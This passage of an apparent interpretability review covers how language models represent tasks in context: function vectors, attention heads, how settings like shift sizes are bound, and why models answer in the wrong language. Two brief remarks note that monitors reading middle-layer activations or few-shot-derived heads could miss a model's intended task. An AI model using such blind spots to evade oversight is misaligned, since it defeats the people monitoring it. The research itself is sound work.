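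Other vectors can steer a model to the correct answer even when the logit lens rarely finds that answer in the model's activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf used a simpler method than Todd and colleagues, subtracting the average stream over prompts with no examples from the average over prompts with 15. The study compared how often the model answered correctly with this vector added and how often, without it, the logit lens showed the correct word among the top ten at some layer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded more than 10% of the time and the lens did not. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, steering succeeded 88.0% of the time and the lens 5.6%. A small neural network trained to find the answer in the activations succeeded in five of the ten cases.

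Part of this gap may come from how Nadaf measured it. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens (five for most tasks), but the lens counted as a success only if it showed the answer as the next token. At the final layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, yet its success rate on the same capitals task never rose above 7.8%, even with the vector added. So in many of the successful steering runs, the answer probably came after the first token or began with a different token from the one Nadaf checked for.

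The prompts also already named the task, with phrases such as "the capital of", so the vector may mostly have made the model answer directly in the expected form rather than specified the task. Still, even vectors that succeeded more than 90% of the time decoded to incoherent sets of words, which is further evidence that a vector can trigger an operation without containing the answer. Someone monitoring a model by reading likely answers from its middle layers could therefore miss the task it is about to carry out.

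### Adding vectors together

If function vectors represent operations, it might be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and giving the capital of the first item (Rome). They then calculated a vector for the capital of the last item, which should give Paris:

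*v*(last, capital) = *v*(last, copy) + *v*(first, capital) − *v*(first, copy)

The table compares such composed vectors with two other ways of getting GPT-J to do the same task.

| Task on the last item of a list | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted from examples | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Put the verb into the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
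| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, the composed vector did better than even prompting with ten examples. For translation, it did worse than a vector extracted directly, and for the past tense, it was only a third as accurate as prompting with examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when one mechanism selects the word and another transforms it.

The successes show that a function vector can carry an argument as well as an operation. The sum keeps the operation but changes its argument, the target item, from first to last. The English-to-French vector also includes an argument, the output language. In both cases, though, the argument had the same value in every prompt used to build the vector.

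Vectors also add up within a single prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples and works like one representative example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a similar idea on function vectors, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They blocked attention so that the last token could see only one example and the query, and extracted a vector *v*ᵢ for each example *i*. They then fitted the vector for the whole prompt as

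*v* ≈ *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

with one weight for each position in the prompt, the same across a batch of prompts. On average, the sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance in the real vectors. When the researchers added it to prompts with no examples, it recovered most of the real vector's effect.

The sum gives more weight to informative examples. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which some examples fit more than one task. For example, "cut → cut" fits both forming the past tense and copying. In one set of past-tense prompts, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. When the researchers prevented the examples from exchanging information, the function-vector heads gave these three 32% of their attention, close to the 30% of an equal share. When the examples could exchange information, the three got 61%. A model can therefore give an example more weight because the other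 examples leave the task unclear.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, had been the leading explanation for in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5% to 15% of their heads in the other five.

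Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy on few-shot tasks much more than disabling induction heads, especially in the larger models. Heads that score high on one measure also tend to score fairly high on the other, so they repeated the induction-head test while leaving the top function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then lowered accuracy only about as much as disabling random heads.

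Earlier studies reached the opposite conclusion partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads did matter more for that. Yang and colleagues also found that removing induction heads had a large effect on classification, but they scored heads by their attention to the labels in the examples. Yin and Steinhardt scored them on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the two studies probably removed different heads.

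The two kinds of head are nevertheless related. During training, many function-vector heads first behave like induction heads, then lose that behaviour as their function-vector score rises. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction, the simpler copying mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Which heads count as function-vector heads depends on the search method. Adler and colleagues estimated each head's average output on ordinary text and chose the heads whose output on task prompts differed most from it. In Gemma 2 2B, only two or three of their top ten heads were also in the top ten found by patching. The patching heads scored 91% on capitals, against 1% for Adler and colleagues' heads, but 0% against 38% on translation into French. In GPT-J, the two sets shared four to seven heads and worked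 equally well. A list of ten heads is therefore best read as one set that can carry the task, and other heads may also do so.

### When the task representation is present

A function vector comes from the last token before the answer. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) asked whether a usable task representation exists elsewhere in the prompt. They marked the questions and answers in their examples with "Q:" and "A:", then extracted task vectors from each of these format tokens in Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters.

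Vectors from the colon just before an answer made the model perform the task in a prompt with no examples, while vectors from the other format tokens almost never did. Yet once the model had read at least one example, a linear probe could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt was about from nearly all of these tokens. Information about the task was therefore present throughout, but only at the colon before the answer was it in a form that could determine the model's output.

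The usable representation can also cover only part of the request. Li and colleagues gave the models examples whose answers had several parts, each requiring a different task, such as an antonym followed by something else. A vector from the colon restored only the first part. Representations of later parts formed at the commas between the answers, but transferring those alone did not fully restore the later tasks. If requests in ordinary language work the same way, a model asked to translate a paragraph and then send it would not hold both operations in one active vector from the start.

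The vector transferred poorly on two of the 14 simple tasks, even with 32 examples. Both tasks involved counting items in a list. The models learned to do them from the prompt, but the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. Some tasks may need information spread over several tokens or layers, which a single vector cannot replace.

### Vectors from instructions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from few-shot prompts, while most users give instructions. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Instructions have no labels to shuffle, so they broke the task by replacing the instruction with uninformative text of similar length and probability: tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia, or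 instructions for other tasks. The rest of the method was the same.

The method worked on about 50 simple tasks. In the best models, adding an instruction vector raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%. But instructions and examples relied mostly on different heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. That is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. The top instruction heads also had smaller individual effects than the top example heads, which suggests that models spread the work of interpreting an instruction over more components.

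Davidson and colleagues also built function vectors using heads identified with one kind of prompt and those heads' outputs on the other. Combining heads identified with instructions and their outputs on example prompts usually worked better than the reverse. So the heads that matter for instructions seem to play some part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples contribute less to following instructions.

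Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which could explain why giving a model both an instruction and examples helps. For some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention.

Instruction vectors depend more on training after pretraining than vectors from examples do. In the OLMo 2 models, which have public checkpoints from several training stages, vectors from examples worked at every stage. Instruction vectors worked less well in the base model, but improved after training on sample responses and again after training on preferences between responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

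The few-shot results therefore only partly carry over to instructions. An instruction produces a representation that researchers can extract and move to another prompt, but a monitor built on the heads found in few-shot experiments would miss 13 to 16 of the top 20 instruction heads in these models. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not detect a common representation that exists, and their models had at most 8 billion parameters.

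Their tasks also barely test argument binding. In "Map a country to its capital city", only the country varies, and it comes after the instruction in a fixed place. In a request to translate the second paragraph into Portuguese and send it to Alex Chen, the values are inside the instruction, and the model has to match each one to its role. An instruction vector is an average over several wordings and many queries, so a name that changed between requests would mostly average out. These vectors can show that a model represents "send a message" as an operation, but not how it keeps track of who should receive a particular message.

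## Whether the task representation includes the task's settings

Suppose every example in a prompt shifts a month by three, so that March becomes June. The model has to infer both an operation, shifting, and a *setting*, an argument with the same value in every example, which here is three. It could represent "shift by three" as a single task with no special connection to "shift by four", or it could represent "shift" and "three" separately. If they are separate, a researcher could replace the three with a four without changing the operation, and the model could also lose the three but still shift months.

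The vectors for different shifts can't settle this by themselves. One can always write the vector for a shift of *k* as an average over all the shifts plus a difference:

*v*ₖ = *v̄* + *d*ₖ

The question is whether the two parts do different jobs, so that changing *d*ₖ changes the size of the shift and nothing else.

### Shifting months by *k*

In August 2026, a forum post described an experiment on this question with Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers used Todd and colleagues' method to build 12 function vectors, one for each shift from 0 to 11 months. The vectors shared 80% to 95% of their content, and the size of the shift appeared as a correction added to this shared part. The correction was not just noise, since vectors for different shifts were 9 to 16 times further apart than two versions of the same vector built from separate halves of the prompts.

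The researchers also built vectors from examples that used only some of the months, and these passed three common checks. The model could do the task from the prompts. Two versions of each vector were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 (1 means the same direction). Adding the vectors to prompts without examples raised the average accuracy over all 12 shifts, from 8% to 26% even with the worst set of vectors.

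Yet most of those vectors did not produce the intended shift. With vectors built from September to December, 95% of the outputs were the month just before or after the one in the query. For example, a vector that should have turned February into July would usually have given January or March.

To expose this, the researchers computed a margin over the shifts from 2 to 10:

margin = share of outputs that are the correct month − share that are a neighbouring month

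A margin of +1 means the vector always performs the intended shift, and −1 means it always gives a neighbour of the queried month. The margin excludes shifts of 0, 1 and 11, for which the correct answer is the queried month or one of its neighbours.

| Months used in the examples | Different months per prompt (average) | Accuracy with examples, on the hardest shift | Margin of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
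| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

All four sets with less variety made the task easier for the model but produced worse vectors. Unfamiliar months were not the cause, since the September-to-December vectors had a margin of exactly −1 on queries about those same months. None of the 672 layer and strength settings tested gave the bad vectors a positive margin.

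These vectors carry some information about *k*, although the post describes them as ignoring it completely. For any queried month, each possible answer is correct for exactly one of the 12 shifts. If the model's answers didn't depend on *k*, its accuracy would therefore average 1/12, or 8%, which is what it scores without a vector by repeating the queried month. With these vectors, it scores 26%. Always being right for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 and always wrong for the rest would give 25%, so the vectors probably still distinguished "same", "next" and "previous", but no longer distinguished the larger shifts.

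The researchers suggest that examples with only three different months do not fully specify the task, and that the vector defaults to a familiar operation such as naming the next item. This seems doubtful, because a single pair is enough to determine the size of a shift. Given the same prompts, the model also shifted months correctly, even when the queried month was not in the examples. Information about *k* must therefore have reached the answer by a route that the vector did not capture.

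This evidence comes from one forum post about one model and one family of tasks. The best vectors had a margin of only 0.35, and vectors made by Hendel and colleagues' method had negative margins for every set of months. The model may combine the setting with the operation in a way that is hard to extract, or the researchers may have averaged the wrong heads.

### Finding *k* in addition

A similar experiment with numbers suggests that the choice of heads matters a great deal. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models five examples of adding a constant *k* between 1 and 30, such as "12 → 15" for *k* = 3. The inputs came from the same range for every *k*, so the models could infer *k* only from the input-output pairs.

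Todd and colleagues had scored attention heads one at a time. Hu and colleagues instead gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct a weight between 0 and 1. They trained the weights so that the weighted sum of the heads' average outputs, added to a prompt with no examples, produced the right answer. A penalty on the total weight pushed most weights to zero and left 33 heads that mattered. Adding up these heads' outputs gave 85% accuracy, close to the 87% the model reached with examples. The 33 heads that Todd and colleagues' method ranked highest gave 31%.

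The next step separated *k* from the rest. For 30 of the 33 heads, the researchers replaced the output for a particular *k* with the head's average over all values of *k*. Those heads still contributed to the vector but no longer indicated which number to add:

*v*ₖ = sum of 30 heads' averages over all *k* + sum of three heads' averages for this *k*

Accuracy was still 79%, so the shared part and the specific part do have different functions in this model. Hu and colleagues suspect that many of the heads outside the main three mostly make the answer a number, so the shared part may not represent "add".

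In each of the three heads, six directions out of 128 accounted for 97% of the variation between values of *k*. Four varied with the last digit of *k*, in wave patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and the other two varied with its rough size. When the researchers kept only the last-digit directions of the strongest head, the answer's last digit was usually right even if the whole answer was wrong. When they removed those directions, the last digit was wrong. A model could therefore lose part of a setting and, for example, add 13 instead of 23.

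The model also gets *k* through routes other than the three heads. When the researchers averaged out *k* in these heads on ordinary prompts with examples, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% rather than to zero.

They also tested Llama 3.2 3B, the model in the month experiment. On addition, heads chosen by Todd and colleagues' method gave 10% accuracy, while heads chosen by training the weights gave 75%. The month experiment used Todd and colleagues' method, so its missing shifts may reflect the extraction method more than the model. But better head selection does not always solve the problem. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which processes numbers one digit at a time, the selected heads gave only 34%, compared with 91% from real examples.

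### Off-by-one addition

In the add-*k* task, the examples supply a number that the operation needs. They can also supply an adjustment to an operation that the model already knows. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the expected answer is 7. All six models they tested could learn this, and they did better with more examples. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers traced the extra "+1" through three groups of attention heads:

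1. At each answer in the examples, the first group attends to the equals sign before it, where the model has already started to predict the ordinary sum. Ye and colleagues infer that these heads register the mismatch between 2 and 3.
2. At the last equals sign, the second group attends to the earlier answers and writes the "+1" into the residual stream.
3. The third group, in the last two layers, appears to combine this with other information to settle the answer.

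The second group has six main heads. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on ordinary addition prompts. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

Several heads together produce the "+1". For an input *x*, one head makes *x* + 1 more likely, another makes *x* − 1 less likely, and a third makes all digits above *x* more likely. The same heads also work for offsets of −2, −1 and 2, and their output changes with the offset. One of them mainly handles offsets of 2 in either direction. The offset therefore behaves like a value that the model can change within a reusable mechanism. These heads also contribute when the examples shift the letter of a multiple-choice answer, or replace each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet.

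The mechanism does poorly when the adjustment applies only under some condition. Addition in base 8 gives the same digits as ordinary addition unless the last digits add up to 8 or more, in which case the result needs correcting. For example, the ordinary sum of 25 and 16 is 41, and adding 2 gives the base 8 answer, 43. Gemma had partly learned to add 2, but not when to do so. It made a correction in 7% of the cases that needed none, and left out all or part of the correction in 84% of one kind of case that needed it and 83% of another.

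Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the three groups do not fully explain the behaviour and that they tested only adjustments involving some kind of shift.

### When the prompt states the number

Instructions usually state a setting in words, so the model can read it from a specific place. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They searched the residual stream at the last token for one small set of directions that held only the month and another that held only the offset. If a set holds only the month, copying the values along those directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December", two months after October.

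Such swaps worked more than 95% of the time just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Just after it, success at swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, because the layer had begun to combine the month with the offset. The month and the offset are therefore separable only up to that point.

To find the month six months after August, the model uses ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When researchers copied this intermediate result into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14.

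Some of the model's errors look like a lost setting but come from a later step. With offsets of up to 24 months, the model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when it was larger. On the questions it got wrong, copying the intermediate result into addition prompts produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, the model could reach 30 and still fail to convert it to June. This is a lack of ability, because the model had already bound both arguments correctly.

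The researchers could also change the answer by setting the sum directly, but they had to make the relevant activations ten times their normal size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a less technical account of the same work, describes the explanation as incomplete for this reason.

### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to change three parts of a request independently in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They gave the model the prompt *The opposite of "small" is* in English, French and Chinese. They approximated its feed-forward layers with millions of *features*, components that each tend to become active for a recognisable concept. They then traced which features led to the answer and replaced one group of features at a time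 in the original model.

| Part of the request | Where the features were | What replaced them | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation: antonym | Last token, middle layers | Features for synonyms | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Operand: small | The word "small", early layers | Features for heat, from the word "hot" | An antonym of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Language | Last token, first few layers | Features for another language | The antonym of "small", in the other language |

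The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but worked in all three languages, so neither the operation nor the operand seems tied to the output language.

The operation swap took effect only when the synonym features reached about four times their normal activation, and the researchers used six times. The result shows that the network can respond to a change in the operation alone, but it is weaker evidence about how the network works at normal activation. The experiment also used only a few words, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as selected successes. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

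The method also treated each head's attention pattern as fixed, although the antonym features seem to work largely by changing that pattern. So it could show that these features mattered, but not how they turned "small" into "large".

A follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), filled part of this gap by breaking each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features. In the French prompt, features for "opposite" at the last token influenced how a few heads attended to the adjective. When the researchers suppressed these features in those heads, the model lost the operation but kept the operand and the language, answering "petit" itself or similar French words such as "faible" instead of "grand".

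In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested operation swaps on a larger scale, with 34 relations such as country to capital. In Llama 3 8B, they replaced about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream with values from a prompt for a different relation. The model then followed the new relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% when they replaced an equal number of random dimensions. But they made the swap at layer 30 of 32, where the model may already have worked out much of the answer, so the swap could have carried over part of the new answer along with the relation.

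### When a setting can be separated or lost

These experiments suggest two conditions for separating a setting from its operation. The model must reuse one mechanism for many values, as it does for the offsets in off-by-one addition, and the intervention must come before the network combines the value with the operand. In the calendar questions, for example, the activations after layer 18 mostly hold the number 14, which could come from six months after August or four months after October, so the offset can't be recovered from that sum alone.

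A model can lose an operation's setting and still perform the operation if it has a default to use instead. Without the "+1", Gemma gave the ordinary sum. With the poor month vectors, Llama gave an adjacent month. A check that looks only for a number or a month would accept both answers. Average accuracy can also obscure the error because the default is sometimes correct. A better test scores each value of the setting separately and counts how often the model gives the default instead. The default output language may be English. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for "large" in Claude 3.5 Haiku often promoted the English word more strongly than its equivalents in other languages.

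## Output language: the right task in the wrong language

Researchers understand how models bind the output language better than how they bind most other arguments. A program can easily identify the language of an answer, and parallel translations let an experimenter change the language of a text but keep its meaning. When models don't answer in the requested language, they often default to English.

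### Language confusion and its measures

Translation researchers call this failure off-target translation. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, gave it the broader name *language confusion* and built a benchmark to measure it in 15 languages. They distinguish between responses written entirely in the wrong language, responses with some lines in the wrong language, and responses with single foreign words in otherwise correct text. If the user asked for Portuguese, a response entirely in Spanish is clearly a binding error, but a stray English word is closer to a mistake in carrying out the task, since the rest of the text is in the right language.

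The benchmark covers two ways of specifying a language. In its cross-lingual prompts, the user writes in English and asks for a response in another language, as in "Respond in French". In its monolingual prompts, the user writes in a language such as Korean and expects an answer in that language without asking for it. *OLA* (2026) adds a third situation, in which the user mixes languages and the model has to infer from context which one to use.

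A language-identification program checks each line of a response, and a simpler test looks for stray words. This gives two scores:

line-level pass rate = responses with every line in the right language ÷ all responses

word-level pass rate = responses that also have no stray words ÷ responses that pass the line check

The word-level rate can mislead on its own. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in perfect Arabic. Its line-level rate is 1%, but its word-level rate is 100%. Marchisio and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two, which here is about 2%. Both rates count a response as a failure if it contains a single error, so they don't measure how much of the response is in the wrong language. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) also measures the share of wrong-language tokens in each response.

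In 2024, Llama 3 70B Instruct passed the line check on 46% of monolingual prompts and never answered a Korean prompt entirely in Korean. GPT-4o passed on 98.9% of monolingual prompts but 92.4% of cross-lingual ones, which name the output language explicitly but are otherwise in English. GPT-4o also did worse on complex prompts (82%) than on the two sets of simpler ones (97% to 98%), though prompt length alone showed no clear effect. Command R's pass rate depended on where the prompt named the language. It was about 85% when a separate sentence at the start or end named the language, but 69% when the language was part of the request, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

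Training on English instructions seems to cause much of the problem. On monolingual prompts in six languages, the base version of Llama 3 70B answered in the right language 94.7% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 12.1%. When Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Command R on English instructions, its rate on monolingual prompts fell from 86% to 78%. When they fine-tuned the same base model with a tenth of the data in other languages, the rate rose from 86% to 98%.

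### How common the failure is now

Leading models now rarely use the wrong script in ordinary translation. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Confusion Gate* by having models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They used only sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters, and counted responses with at least one character from a wrong script.

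| Model | Responses with Chinese or Japanese characters | Responses with Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

These figures are not comparable with the 2024 pass rates. Zhang and colleagues avoided the earlier benchmark because some of its prompts call for a mixture of languages and its language detector makes mistakes, so some of the failures it counts are not real. But a check of scripts can't distinguish Spanish from Portuguese.

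Smaller open models do worse, though how much worse depends on what counts as an error. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on the benchmark's cross-lingual prompts in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. It found that 94% of responses were free of wrong languages if English words were ignored, but only 44% if every English word counted as an error. The first figure misses lapses into English, the most common default, and the second counts legitimate abbreviations and technical terms as errors, so the true rate is somewhere in between.

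Leading models differ more when the user only implies the output language. *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) tested models on 182 conversations in German, Chinese, Spanish or Arabic in which the user's last message switched to English. GPT-5 answered in English 95% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 74%, DeepSeek V3.1 52%, Claude Opus 4.5 8% and Command R+ 1%. When the user switched from English to another language, all five answered in the new language at least 88% of the time.

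Staying in the earlier language is not necessarily an error, because a user might prefer continuity. But the researchers also tested the system prompt "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message". Under that rule, an answer in the earlier language is a binding error, yet Claude Opus 4.5 still answered in English only 7% of the time. The rule does not name English, so the model still had to work out which language the rule required. For four of the five models, task accuracy was within three points of its level in conversations that stayed in the earlier language. GPT-5's accuracy fell by six points.

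Ordinary accuracy scoring can also misclassify a failure to bind the output language as a lack of knowledge. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) added an irrelevant foreign sentence to English factual questions. A Hindi sentence could make Llama 3.1 8B answer in Hindi, while three other models more often declined to answer. A scorer that looks for the exact English answer marks a correct answer in Hindi as a hallucination.

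### Separate heads for language and meaning

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, tested whether models represent the target language separately from the operation of translating. They used models of up to 27 billion parameters and translated whole sentences between English and ten other languages, in both directions. Each normal prompt had five sentences with their translations and then a new sentence, with no instruction. The method extends the one that Todd and colleagues used to find function vectors:

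1. **Remove the language.** Replace the example translations with correct translations into other languages. The examples still show that the answer should keep the meaning, but not which language to use.
2. **Remove the meaning.** In a separate prompt, replace the example translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. The examples now show the language but not the task of translating.
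3. **Choose a position.** A translated sentence has many tokens. Find the one where the normal and altered prompts lead to the most different predictions, and supply the correct translation up to that point.
4. **Patch one head at a time.** As in the original method, measure how much each head's average output from normal prompts raises the probability of the correct next token.

*Language heads* are those with a large effect when the language is missing, and *translation heads* are those with a large effect when the meaning is missing. The shuffled labels of Todd and colleagues correspond to removing the meaning. Shuffling the answers in an English-to-French prompt breaks the pairs but leaves every answer in French, so this method would tend to miss language heads.

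Only 5 to 10 heads, under 1% of the total, stood out for each kind, and they were largely the same in all 20 translation directions. The researchers measured the overlap between the two kinds with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For the top 5% of each kind in Gemma 3 12B, the index was 0.13, which means about 23% of the heads in each set were also in the other. Two random sets of this size would score about 0.03, so the sets are mostly separate but overlap more than chance would predict.

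The researchers then gave Gemma a sentence marked only with "Q:" and "A:". As the model wrote, they added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each set to its residual stream. The model translated about as well as with an explicit instruction. Adding the outputs of only one kind of head gave poor translations.

They could also combine a language vector from one translation direction with a meaning vector from another. Translation quality stayed about the same, with exceptions such as Wolof, a language the models handle poorly in general. So the operation and its setting can be changed separately here, much as they could when Lindsey and colleagues swapped the language of an antonym in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a smaller Gemma model, the strongest language head's output for Portuguese decoded to words such as "Brazilian" and "Portuguese", while the strongest translation head's output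 decoded to an incoherent mixture of scripts.

Lasnier and colleagues also tested Gemma with the outputs of some heads set to zero, this time using an instruction that named both languages. When they removed language heads making up 1% of Gemma's heads, it could no longer translate from English into the requested language and mixed several languages in one sentence. When they removed translation heads instead, it often repeated the source sentence or translated it badly. When the target was English, it kept writing English whichever heads they removed. English therefore seems to be a default that the language heads have to override for Gemma to write in another language.

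The researchers found these heads using examples, but removing the heads also damaged translation prompted by an instruction. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples mostly rely on different heads. Output language may be an exception, although the two studies used different models and tasks.

### When the language reaches the answer

In word translation, the output language reaches the last position of the prompt at an earlier layer than the word to translate does. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, showed this in Llama 2 7B by patching between two prompts. The first prompt asked for an Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the second asked for a Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

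| Layer of the copy | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying at layers 12 to 16 induces a binding error in which the model still translates the right word, but into the wrong language. At these layers, the last position already holds the output language but not the word, which reaches it from the word's own position a few layers later.

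This order alone doesn't show that the concept and the output language are independent. The model might have a separate procedure for each pair of languages, with every concept tied to the language it came in. An earlier version of the work, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* by Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), describes two further tests. In the first, the researchers replaced the activations at the word itself, and the model gave "book" in Chinese, so the concept changed but the output language did not.

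Second, they averaged the activations for "book" over prompts with five different input languages and used that average instead. The model became more likely to give the correct Chinese word. This suggests that the concept is separable from its language, since averaging inseparable versions should have produced a muddled representation.

The same pattern appeared in several other models, including Llama 2 70B. But the prompts were lists of single words, and the researchers tracked only the first token of each answer. Dumas and colleagues also cite a parallel study of factual recall that found the opposite order, so models do not always determine the language first.

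### The token where the language switches

A response often starts in the right language and then switches to another. The *confusion point* is the position of the first token in the wrong language, and that token strongly influences what follows. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) replaced that token in the answers of Llama 3 8B with the one a multilingual version of the model would have chosen. On monolingual prompts, this raised the share of responses entirely in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%. The multilingual version scored 96.8%.

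Some switches come from unlucky sampling. Models usually draw each token at random from a small set of likely candidates. In a small sample of Command R's Chinese answers, Marchisio and colleagues found nine confusion points, where the candidate set averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, lowered Command R's word-level pass rate from 97.2% to 86.5%.

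In other cases, the model ranks a token in the wrong language first. Zhang and colleagues examined the points where Qwen3-8B had a token from another language among its candidates, and found that this token ranked first 56.74% of the time. Always choosing the top-ranked token therefore lowered the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only slightly, from 4.5% to 4.2%. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time, so the model nearly always had a usable alternative.

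Part of this preference comes from the length of the tokens' output vectors. The score of a token *i* depends on its output vector *e*ᵢ and the model's final activation *h*:

score = *h* · *e*ᵢ = ‖*h*‖ × ‖*e*ᵢ‖ × cos(*h*, *e*ᵢ)

A longer vector therefore gives a token a higher score, even if it points no closer to *h*. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less common languages. In one example, dividing each score by the length of the token's vector removed the wrong-language tokens from the top ten. But length can't explain mixing between English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors.

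Nie and colleagues traced the failures in Llama 3 8B to the last few layers. They decoded each layer's activations into words and found mostly English in the early and middle layers, even before correct answers in other languages. In correct answers, words in the target language overtook English in the last layers, but this didn't happen at confusion points, where the output switches to the wrong language.

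This seems to conflict with the patching result, in which the language was in place by layer 12 of 32. Both could be true if the model represents the right language in its middle layers but fails to use it when choosing a word. Nie and colleagues did not test whether the middle layers represented the right language in the failed cases, and they studied only monolingual prompts.

### Remedies and their side effects

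Adding examples to the prompt is the simplest remedy. A single example raised the cross-lingual pass rate of the base version of Command R from 1% to 91%, even though the example was not in the requested language. For the instruction-tuned version, one example raised the cross-lingual pass rate from 68% to 83% but lowered the monolingual rate from 99% to 68%.

Editing attention heads can also help, but it can easily damage the translation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, found that Llama 2 7B, prompted without examples, used the wrong language in 45% of English-to-German translations and 2% of German-to-English ones. Adding a function vector for Chinese-to-English translation removed 73% of the language errors in that direction, but lowered BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation,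 by 37%.

The researchers then kept only the heads that mattered in all four translation directions they studied, and divided the vector among them. For English to German, language errors fell from 45% to 6% and BLEU rose from 12.6 to 22.3. Five examples in the prompt did better, with 4% errors and a BLEU of 25.4. The choice of heads may be part of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues located them by mismatching the example translations, which doesn't change their language, and Lasnier and colleagues later classed three of the top five as translation heads.

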